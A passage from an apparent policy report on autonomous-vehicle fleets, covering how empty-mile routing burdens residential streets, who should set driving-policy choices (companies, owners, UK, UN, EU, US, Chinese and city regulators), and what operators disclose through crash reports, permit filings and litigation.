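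Noise works differently, because people judge loudness by ratios. Suppose a main road has 1,000 cars an hour and a cul-de-sac has 5, and the operator moves 50 cars an hour from the main road to the cul-de-sac. If all the cars are equally loud, the main road gets quieter by about 0.2 decibels, which nobody can hear. The cul-de-sac gets louder by about 10 decibels, which most people perceive as twice as loud. Electric cars are quieter than most at low speed, so the real increase would be smaller, but people on the main road would still barely benefit.

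The right to use a street also belongs to each person separately. Anyone may walk in a public park, but a company that wants to hold a race there every morning needs a permit, even though each runner is doing much the same thing as a walker. A single driver is unlikely to pass Baum's house 50 times in an hour because doing so would be tedious, but dispatch software can cause the same traffic at almost no cost and without anyone at the company noticing. What it means for a street to be open can also change. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, points out that the idea of a jaywalker appeared only after cars had changed what roads were for. Gilbert expects self-driving fleets to change roads again, and proposes that designers of fleet routing monitor measures of its wider effects and optimise for them too.

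The fleets have not been spreading their traffic. In Palo Alto and Atlanta, the cars converged on one street while similar streets nearby presumably had few. In Westchester, Hayes found them using free kerb space that residents already had to share with airport travellers. An operator that believed in equal shares would rotate its routes and waiting places, and could show from its logs that it had done so.

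Complaints can make the distribution even less equal. Hudson got Waymo off his block by pressing the company and a councilmember. Baum, who coordinates safety for his street and has an email list of about 40 neighbours, wrote to the council, the police and the city manager. If an operator removes cars only from streets that complain, the cars will tend to end up where people have less time to complain, speak less English or are less confident that anyone will answer. No public data show whether this has happened, because the location of empty miles is confidential.

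An operator can avoid it by applying one limit on empty passes and night-time waiting to every residential street, whether or not anyone has complained. Trips that start or end on the street should be exempt, since residents request them. Most of the displaced cars would use main roads or paid car parks. The staging study suggests that the extra driving would be modest, and the operator's customers would face slightly higher fares or longer waits as a result.

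## Settling who has the authority to decide

A limit of five empty passes an hour would protect a street only if somebody had the right to choose that number and make the operator follow it. Today the operator makes most of these choices simply because it writes the software. Vehicle owners, national regulators, cities and the public could each take over some of them. These groups differ in what they know, whom they answer to, and whether they would suffer any of the harm.

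### Company staff

Waymo has published more than most operators about how it approves changes to how its vehicles drive. In 2020 Nick Webb and colleagues at the company described a tiered process in which specialists assess a new software release and senior executives on a safety board settle the most important questions. In 2025 Francesca Favaro and colleagues, also at Waymo, added approval criteria, including predicted collision risk and performance in collision-avoidance tests.

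In outline, engineers combine their changes into a candidate release, and other staff collect evidence on it from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Reviewers compare the evidence with each criterion. Senior leaders then accept the remaining risk or send the release back. The two papers explain the kinds of evidence Waymo uses but don't give the pass marks, and setting those marks involves much of the value judgement.

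Tesla has said far less about its approvals. Its executives often announce driving policy on social media, as Elluswamy did when he rejected a maximum-speed control. In December 2025 an owner asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether the supervised software now allowed texting at the wheel. Musk replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every American state bans texting while driving.

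Company staff have a strong claim to make the detailed choices because they know what the software can do and can correct a mistake within hours. But their employer gains from faster trips and fewer complaints from passengers, while most pedestrians have no dealings with it. A safety board can resist some commercial pressure, though its members work for the same company.

Internal approval also works only for changes that reach the approvers. In the earlier example, an engineer cut the weight on injury risk by 40% to stop test cars from hesitating, and the simulated tests still passed. A review that looks only at test results would approve this change. An operator could require someone outside the product team to also sign off whenever an update changes the planner's exchange rate by more than a few percent. The same rule should cover dispatch and routing, where a seemingly minor change can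 send fifty cars down one street.

### Vehicle owners and the ethical knob

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that the person in the car should choose between protecting passengers and protecting people outside. Their "ethical knob" would run from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The car would combine this setting with the probability of harm to each side. In the example of the cyclist and the truck, a passenger who turned the knob far enough towards egoistic would make the car move closer to the cyclist.

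One attraction of the knob is that it makes an identifiable person morally and legally responsible again, much as in ordinary driving. It also respects disagreement. The philosopher Jason Millar has compared such choices to those of patients with implanted defibrillators, who may decide when a doctor should switch the device off. But the comparison is weak on a crucial point, because the patient's decision mainly affects the patient, while setting the knob to egoistic puts a stranger at risk.

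Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting. They thought that free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose each person faces 10 units of risk a year when all cars are impartial. An egoistic setting takes 1 unit off the risk to a car's own passengers and adds 3 units for people outside, the same ratio as moving from the middle of the lane towards the cyclist. If everyone spends time both inside and outside cars, a buyer's risk is:

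| | Everyone else chooses impartial | Everyone else chooses egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer chooses impartial | 10 | 13 |
| The buyer chooses egoistic | 9 | 12 |

A buyer is safer with the egoistic setting whatever others choose. But if every buyer chooses it, each faces 12 units of risk instead of the 10 they would face if every car were impartial. A law requiring the impartial setting would therefore leave every buyer better off.

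The argument assumes that the egoistic setting adds more risk for people outside the car than it removes for passengers. If it added only half a unit for people outside, everyone's risk would fall to 9.5 units when everyone chose it. The argument also assumes that people share the risks roughly evenly. Someone who never rides in a car would face 3 more units of risk and gain nothing. This strengthens the case for a mandatory setting on grounds of fairness, but the case is then no longer a simple appeal to everyone's self-interest.

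The case against an unrestricted knob is convincing, even though someone must still choose the mandatory setting and a government could choose badly for millions of cars at once. The EU clause on people outside the vehicle already rules out the knob's egoistic end for the vehicles it covers. Tesla's speed profiles resemble a knob without that restriction. Users could reasonably keep the choices whose drawbacks fall mostly on themselves, such as a gentler ride or a longer route that avoids the freeway.

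### Britain's attempt to define safe enough

Britain has gone through the question of authority more openly than most countries. Its law traditionally licensed drivers as competent and then held them accountable, and the UK Government has argued that automated vehicles need equivalent mechanisms for the organisations that develop and deploy them. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three possible safety standards before their final report in 2022:

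| Candidate standard | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | Sets aside the drunk, tired and distracted drivers who pull the average down |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | Concentrates on blame, so a car might pass despite often failing to avoid other people's mistakes |
| Safer overall than the average human driver | Allows a fleet to do worse in some situations if it does better in others |

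All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The report's contents, as published by the Scottish Law Commission, also list the views that all three standards were too low and that risk should be distributed equitably. The commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, making a minister responsible for the choice.

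In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament required a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as competent and careful human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

The Department for Transport asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. In its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), it counted eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers and four local governments, but no disability groups. Some respondents objected that the process would rely too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, and compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human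 drivers and the regulation of medicines. A few wanted more democratic scrutiny.

The department also commissioned six deliberative public workshops in three places. This format gives participants time to learn about a subject and discuss tradeoffs before they form a view, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. Participants gave moderate support to the competent and careful standard, and more when they understood that it was higher than the standard of average driving. Many found the phrase "competent and careful" ambiguous. They described good driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom by crash rates. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

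On June 17, 2026, the government published a draft statement for consultation in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" competent and careful drivers, although the Act allowed a higher one. The department's main reasons were that nobody had defined a higher standard, that the new UN rules use the same benchmark, and that extra requirements could delay the safety benefits. It also cited research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, so the department wasn't simply following public opinion.

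The draft's ten principles cover traffic law, control of the vehicle, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictability, safety for all, vulnerable road users, emergency services, the vehicle's design limits and local conditions. The draft doesn't rank them, so when two conflict, the company must propose which matters more and the minister must decide whether to accept the proposal. For example, when a delivery truck blocks the lane, the principle on traffic law requires the car to stay behind the solid line, while a predictable human driver might well go round the truck.

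### Disproportionate risk to one group

Principle 6 comes closest to a rule on how to distribute risk. A self-driving vehicle should improve road safety "for all", which includes minimising risk to its occupants and other road users, and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

Suppose automated vehicles replaced much of the driving in a city and changed the number of serious injuries each year as follows:

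| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Pedestrians | 60 | 50 | −17% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 24 | +20% |
| Total | 180 | 114 | −37% |

This would satisfy the Act's aim of safer roads overall. Whether it would satisfy principle 6 depends on what "disproportionate" means. The rise in cyclists' injuries looks disproportionate beside the fall for everyone else, but a company might reply that four extra injuries are proportionate if 70 others are prevented. If people also cycled 20% more, each cyclist's risk per mile would not have changed.

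The department's explanation is stricter than its draft. The department believes that overall improvement "should not come at the expense" of any group's safety, which would rule out the example unless the extra cycling accounted for the rise. The final statement could resolve this ambiguity by forbidding any material increase in a group's risk per mile or per hour of travel. It should also name the groups, because a company that compares only passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could miss an increase among children or wheelchair users.

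A ban on increases would still be hard to enforce from injury counts alone. A yearly count of 20 typically varies by four or five through chance, so the increase among cyclists might be due to chance alone. The minister must also apply the principles before a vehicle has driven widely in Britain, when most of the evidence will come from simulation and trials.

### Why Britain set no numerical target

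Some people suggested a numerical target in both the call for evidence and the workshops, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this for now because British trials will be too small to show whether a company has met such a target. It added that risk varies by type of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise.

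The first reason is sound. About 1,600 people died on Britain's roads in 2023, over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or just under 0.5 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A pilot of 100 cars, each covering 40,000 miles a year, would need about 150 years to drive that far. The same test for deaths and serious injuries combined would require about 34 million miles, which would take the pilot more than eight years.

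But this argument applies mainly to a target at authorisation, and much less to a later one. If a fleet of 4,000 cars drove 160 million miles a year, about 14 people would be killed or seriously injured annually at the average rate for British roads. A year or two of data could distinguish a much safer fleet from an average one. The transport secretary must already report on the performance of automated vehicles every year, so the government could set a target that takes effect once a fleet passes a certain mileage.

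The department prefers to test behavior, and believes that vehicles that behave like competent and careful drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. That inference is weaker for a fleet than for a person, because every car would share any bad habit the examiner missed.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. The department has promised a summary of the responses, but neither the summary nor a final statement seems to have come out by early December. The final statement must go before Parliament, where either House can block it but not amend it. Members who dislike the wording of principle 6 would have to reject the whole statement or persuade the minister to change it.

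### The new UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on June 24, 2026, in two forms, because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before its maker may sell it and recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement, including most European countries and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. One committee adopted the Regulation and another established the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

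Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than the roughly one-month wait forecast in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries that object don't have to apply the Regulation.

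GTR 26 does not directly bind any party. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it into national law, and must explain why in writing if it decides it can't.

Both sets of rules require a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but they contain few numbers. The draft GTR required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it aim to reduce the severity of collisions it can't avoid, but set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests (session report reproduced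 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

### What a safety case leaves to the manufacturer

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For overtaking cyclists, a simplified one might look like this:

| Part of the case | Example | What the manufacturer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Overtaking a cyclist poses no unreasonable risk | How much risk counts as unreasonable |
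| Argument | The car leaves at least 1.2 metres, as a competent and careful driver would | The distance, and the human driver used for comparison |
| Evidence | 50,000 simulated passes, track tests and trial records | The scenes, the behavior of the simulated cyclists and the pass mark |

Authorities can inspect all of this, audit the company, demand more tests and refuse approval. But the UN rules don't set a required distance, so an official who thinks 1.2 metres is too little has to show that the manufacturer's reasoning is poor or that local traffic law requires more. This takes expertise that a small approval authority may not have.

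How to compare the system with a human driver is also left open. Under guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, manufacturers should explain how they apply the competent and careful standard. They may use a model of a reference driver, a list of expected behaviors, or both, and the guidance doesn't presume that any of these is better. The choice can determine the result. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's comparison with a reference driver covered only the car's braking. A list of expected behaviors might also have covered its speed on the approach.

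The forum considered the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers may therefore apply for their first approvals under Regulation 185 before the guidance is final.

One advantage of leaving these choices open is that a safety case can cover dangers that no regulator thought of. A fixed test can leave people out, as the American airbag test did. The campaign group Consumer Reports (2026) accepts the value of safety cases but wants independent experts to verify them. It warned NHTSA that without such verification, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone determines whether its system is safe enough.

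### Acceptance criteria in the European Union

The EU's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles gives manufacturers similar freedom over the total level of risk. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of technology. The European Commission suggests a benchmark of one death per 10 million hours, but only in a footnote, and the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

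At an average of 30 mph, 10 million hours is 300 million miles, so the benchmark equals about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. That is roughly a third below the British rate and less than a third of the American rate of about 1.2. But a per-hour benchmark allows more deaths per mile at lower speeds. At 15 mph, a realistic average for a taxi in city traffic, it allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the British average for all roads.

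The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wanted the regulation to leave less room for choice. It asked for criteria stricter than current safety levels and based on recent accident data for the area and service in question, warning that decades-old national averages could let safety get worse. The regulation still refers only to "existing accident data".

For some manoeuvres, however, the Commission has set numbers that engineers elsewhere choose themselves. When a car turns across traffic, oncoming drivers should not have to slow down. If traffic is too dense for that, the car may turn only if an oncoming driver who took 1.5 seconds to react could stop in time by braking at 3 m/s². For a driver approaching at 50 km/h, this means a gap of about 3.8 seconds. A manufacturer may depart from such figures if it documents its assumptions and shows that they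 are safe.

Another rule requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. By Waymo's account, its car in Santa Monica slowed by at least 18 km/h, so it might have narrowly failed. Yet a car approaching at 19 km/h could not slow by 20 km/h even if it stopped completely. The rule covers only braking, while the approach speed falls under the general duty to drive at a safe speed and anticipate danger.

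### Washington, the states and the cities

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers how an automated driving system should drive. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect, as with Tesla's rolling stops, so the federal government usually judges a driving policy only after the cars are on the road. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American officials consider good evidence.

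NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On July 31, 2026, it asked for comments, due by July 31, 2027, on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and other subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Operators can use such guidance to decide what to consider, but they may decline to follow it.

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A separate Senate proposal, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would require manufacturers to define the conditions in which their systems can operate safely and keep the vehicles within them, so manufacturers would still decide the limits.

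Federal rules on vehicle design generally override state rules on the same subject, while states license drivers and write traffic law. An ADS falls into both areas because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. A state law on how large a gap a car must leave could be read as either a traffic rule or a design standard.

Many states have in turn taken power away from their cities. A 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin could ask Waymo to keep its cars 1,000 feet from the shooting on West Sixth Street but could do little to compel it. In California, two state agencies issue the permits. One of them, the Public Utilities Commission, voted 3–1 in August 2023 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco, despite objections from the city's fire and transport officials.

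States have a reasonable argument for making these decisions themselves. A robotaxi may cross several city boundaries in one trip, and a town could use safety rules to push traffic onto its neighbours, as Leonia did with its street closures. But a state agency is unlikely to know which alleys have bedroom windows facing them. In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 52% of American adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles use local roads, and 21% did not. The question covered both banning the cars and setting their speed outside a school, and people might well answer differently if asked about each separately.

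### China's national standard

China moved from advice to binding rules in about a year. In July 2025 its science ministry published advisory ethics guidelines for research on driving automation. On July 30, 2026, the government published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles whose systems do the whole driving task, with or without a person ready to take over. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN forum in January that the national rules followed the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions. China's rules therefore seem to leave manufacturers less to decide than the UN rules do.

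Local governments in China have more power over automated vehicles than most American cities do. Shenzhen, Beijing and Wuhan have their own regulations, and local authorities decide where companies may test and carry passengers. These officials know the streets, but they often want to attract the industry too. The public can also get poorer explanations of failures, as it did after the Wuhan outage.

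### Scooter rules as a model for cities

A city can set part of a fleet's policy without writing or even seeing the operator's software, as cities do with shared scooters. In 2018 Los Angeles created the Mobility Data Specification, a common format for exchanging information with scooter companies. The non-profit Open Mobility Foundation now maintains the specification, part of which lets a city publish its rules as computer files. Each rule specifies a type of vehicle, an area, the days and hours it applies, and a limit on speed, parking time or the number of vehicles.

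The operator's servers download the file regularly and pass the limits to the scooters. Each scooter compares its position with the map and reduces motor power when it enters a slow zone. In a no-go zone, the motor cuts out or the app prevents the rider from ending the rental there. A city can change a rule for a street festival and restore it the next morning. In 2021, Paris had companies limit scooters to 10 km/h in about 700 digital zones.

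The method depends on satellite positioning, which can be wrong by several metres, so a scooter on a road beside a slow zone may lose power in traffic. Checking compliance can also require sensitive trip data, which publishing a rule does not. Los Angeles demanded detailed trip locations, and users sued over their privacy, but a federal appeals court ruled for the city in 2022.

Robotaxis suit this method better than scooters because they can usually detect which lane they are in. A city could publish a 12 mph limit for the streets around a school from 8:00 to 8:45 on school days, or a ban on overnight staging near homes. California already requires fleets to obey electronic closures in emergencies, so much of the necessary system exists. But most American cities lack the legal power to impose such rules. They could set terms for scooter companies because they controlled the permits, whereas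 states usually control the permits for robotaxis.

A state could fix this without giving each city a veto. It could decide which kinds of rules cities may publish and the allowed range for each, such as school-zone speed limits between 10 and 20 mph. Cities would then choose the streets, hours and values. Requiring a standard format would spare operators from programming a different system for every town. The state could also exempt main roads from city rules, which would prevent most attempts to divert through traffic.

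### What the public can decide

Paris also asked its residents directly, holding a vote in April 2023 on whether to keep rental scooters. Residents had to vote in person on a single Sunday, and fewer than 8% of those eligible did. Of those who voted, 89% were against keeping the scooters, and the city ended the service that summer. A vote like this has obvious authority, but it offered only yes or no, so people who would have accepted slower scooters couldn't say so.

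In the British workshops, by contrast, participants could discuss the subject properly, but there were few of them and they were asked about a phrase. A city or regulator could give a similar group a real tradeoff, such as how much time passengers would lose if cars passed schools at 12 mph instead of 17, and how much harder a car would hit a child at 17. People who think about driving as behavior could answer that more easily than a question about acceptable deaths per hour. The group should include people who never ride in the cars, since they bear risk too.

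If each choice goes to whoever can best answer for its effects, the result might look like this:

| Choice | Who should set it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety, and the weight given to people outside | National lawmakers, after public deliberation | Strangers need the same protection wherever they meet the fleet |
| School speeds, waiting places and limits on empty trips | Cities, within limits set by the state or nation | The effects are local, and residents can vote councillors out |
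| Gap sizes, thresholds and cost-function weights within those rules | Named company staff | They require knowledge of the software and frequent adjustment |
| Comfort, and driving more gently than the default | Passengers or owners | Most of the cost falls on the person choosing |

The boundary between the first and third rows will cause the most trouble. A legislature can require equal weight for a cyclist and a passenger, but it can't foresee every setting that affects them differently. Regulators will need enough technical staff to notice when an engineering adjustment changes policy, and the power to refer that adjustment for decision to someone accountable to the people at risk.

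## Disclosing the choices that were made

A city that wants robotaxis to pass its schools at 12 mph first has to know how fast they pass now, which a parent with a radar gun could measure in a morning. But nobody outside the company that runs them can see how heavily its planning software weights a cyclist's injury compared with a passenger's, unless the company discloses it.

An operator can disclose three different things about its fleet, as the invented example of overtaking cyclists shows:

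| Type of disclosure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened on the road | The fleet hit three cyclists in 50 million miles |
| Process | How the company manages safety | A safety board checks each release against 12 criteria |
| Choices | What the company decided its cars should do | Cars leave 1.5 metres or wait behind, and a cyclist's injury counts as much as a passenger's |

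Outcomes are the best guide to whether a fleet should be on the road at all, but they are known only after people have been hurt, and even a year of crash counts may not reveal the effect of a single setting. A description of the process shows that somebody considered the question, but not what they decided. If the choice itself is published, people can argue about it and object to a particular number before anyone is injured. Readers need outcomes as well, because a published choice is only an intention, and a car that aims to leave 1.5 metres may often leave less.

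### What each audience gets to see

Most current disclosure covers outcomes and process.

| Where operators disclose | Who can read it | What it mostly covers | What it reveals about choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety pages | Anyone | Outcomes | Very little |
| Release notes and press statements | Customers and reporters | Choices, described in words | The direction of a change, seldom the amount |
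| Federal crash reports | The regulator, and the public in part | Outcomes | Something, mostly in fields that companies may ask to keep confidential |
| California filings | State agencies, and the public in part | Outcomes | Where and when the cars may drive |
| Safety cases | Regulators | Process | Potentially a lot, but confidentially |

Waymo's safety pages compare its crash rates with those of human drivers, and Tesla publishes a similar comparison for its supervised software, but neither company publishes its planner's weights.

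Operators tend to announce choices that people could see anyway. Before the November pause, Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo has also stated its freeway speed rule and its limit of one staged car per block. Tesla told customers in its release notes that "Mad Max" drives faster than "Hurry" but did not say how much faster.

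Companies can also answer a regulator's questions without telling the public anything. Rivers (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that NHTSA had sent Tesla 21 questions about its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, and that the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information.

### Federal crash reports

The main source of public information on individual crashes in the United States is NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes if an ADS or a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vulnerable road user is struck. The five-day limit also applies to an ADS crash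 if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report many of the less serious ADS crashes monthly. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA decided in advance that most of the form can't be confidential, because the police and public databases routinely release the same kind of information. It made three exceptions: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. According to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company may ask NHTSA to withhold these, and the agency keeps them confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request.

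Those three fields reveal the most about a company's choices. The version can link a crash to a particular release, so an analyst could check whether some type of crash became more common after an update that made the cars more assertive. The second field shows whether the company's own operating limits allowed the car to be there. The narrative may show what the car was trying to do.

The narratives in Tesla's robotaxi crash reports revealed how the company used remote operators, as well as what happened in each crash. Tesla was the only ADS operator to withhold every narrative, until it released all 17 in 2026, as described in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In seven of the crashes, another road user had hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In two others, a remote operator had taken over from the software and driven the car into a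 metal fence at 8 mph in one case and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. Tesla let its remote staff drive the cars, whereas Waymo's assistants advise the software.

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, updated in October 2026, found that Tesla still redacted 99.9% of the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, though its cars probably also drive the most miles with these systems on.

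Electrek's reporters have been matching the remaining fields, such as city, time and speed, with local news. In two of the fatal crashes they identified, a Tesla was standing still in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind. A narrative might explain whether the software stopped each car, and under what rule. Tesla redacted the narratives, and the Dutch vehicle authority's file on Tesla's system is also sealed, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

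Some of Tesla's reports have also been very late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after finding many reports of crashes from several months or more earlier, and it sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) the next month. In March 2026, when the agency asked for more data on eight reported incidents, Tesla responded with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covering the material it had marked as business information.

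NHTSA does not intend to expand the order into a broader disclosure programme. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), the agency called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and declined to add fleet mileage, near misses or independent verification. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours to prepare, and can ask for more information when it investigates. That design is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves the public with crash counts and no mileage from which to calculate crash rates. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give people another chance to ask for changes.

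### The senators' letter on Tesla

On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they objected to four features of Tesla's comparison with human drivers:

| What Tesla did | Why it may flatter the software |
|---|---|
| Compared its own airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed | Many towed vehicles had crashes too mild to set off an airbag |
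| Compared its cars with the average American vehicle | The average vehicle is older and has fewer safety features |
| Counted a crash only if the software was on within the last five seconds | A driver may take over earlier than that to escape a situation the software created |
| Relied on data sent automatically by the car | A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it |

The first problem alone could cause a large error. If 40 of every 100 crashes in which a vehicle is towed also set off an airbag (an invented figure), a fleet exactly as safe as the average would appear 60% safer.

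The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. "All details" is an overstatement, since Tesla can withhold only three fields and had already released its robotaxi narratives, but the complaint is fair for the driver-assistance reports. Consumer Reports made a similar objection to redacted narratives in May, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. In Consumer Reports' January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

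Markey and Blumenthal wanted NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type, crash severity and the method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of traffic violations, unplanned stops and interference with emergency vehicles. These would be major improvements, but nearly all of these items are outcomes, so NHTSA would learn that a fleet speeds but not whether the company had set it to.

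### California's filings and safety cases

Until April 2026, California did not require companies with a permit to carry the public to send crash data to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), though companies did so anyway. They must now report crashes, total mileage, system failures and immobilisations, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). An immobilisation report must include how many minutes it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same fleet got stuck at once.

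The definition of an immobilised car leaves out most of the stops that annoyed San Francisco. A driverless car counts only if it can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while it waits for advice and then drives on by itself doesn't count. In more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the December power cut, the car drove on by itself, so at most about 60 would have been reportable. The reporting rules have a similar gap for hard braking, which companies have to report only for vehicles with a testing permit.

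A company's choices are more likely to appear in the safety case it must now submit for a permit. Previously, companies had only NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, which tended to describe their products in general terms. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). The DMV may hire outside experts to help, but they must sign confidentiality agreements.

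A safety case may also go out of date. A company has to seek a modified permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, and Covington's examples include changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. A company that only lowers the weight its planner gives to injuries might never have to tell the DMV.

Britain's draft safety principles leave out explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for what a vehicle did. The Department for Transport considered it and concluded that explainability and protection against hacking were "best dealt with elsewhere". It had already set out its thinking on hacking in another document, but did not say where it would address explainability. The decision makes some sense, because the principles test how a vehicle drives, and a car can drive well without anyone being able to explain what it did. But a minister who has to decide whether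 a company struck the right balance between two conflicting principles will need to know the company's reasons.

### Waymo's trade-secret suit

Waymo has gone to court to keep some of its choices secret. When it applied for a California deployment permit in early 2021, it gave the DMV details of how its cars handle driving tasks and work with support staff. That October, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*, an unidentified party requested the application under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted version, the requester objected, and Waymo released a little more. The DMV then told Waymo that it would release everything unless a court stopped it.

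Waymo sued in January 2022, and a Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction on February 22, as O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior court decision provides roadmap for protecting trade secret information* (2022) confirms. The Sacramento County Superior Court's tentative ruling in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022) explains that California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless this would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". Waymo had filed detailed declarations that competitors would benefit from the information, and nobody had shown that waiting for it would harm anyone.

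The judge heard only one side, because the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how a court would decide if a city argued that residents needed to know what a car does at a dark traffic signal. People in San Francisco found out what Waymos do at dark signals during the December 2025 power cut, when hundreds of the cars were on the city's streets.

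California's records law also requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and much of a fleet policy could be separated in this way. A company has a much better claim to secrecy for its methods than for the rules its cars follow in public. Its method for recognising a cyclist in the rain may have taken years of research and would be valuable to a rival, but the rival can measure how much room the car leaves the cyclist with a camera.

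### The Pinto and the price of a life

Companies keep these choices secret for legal reasons as well as competitive ones. Many company lawyers worry about documents in which the company compares deaths with money, largely because of the Ford Pinto case.

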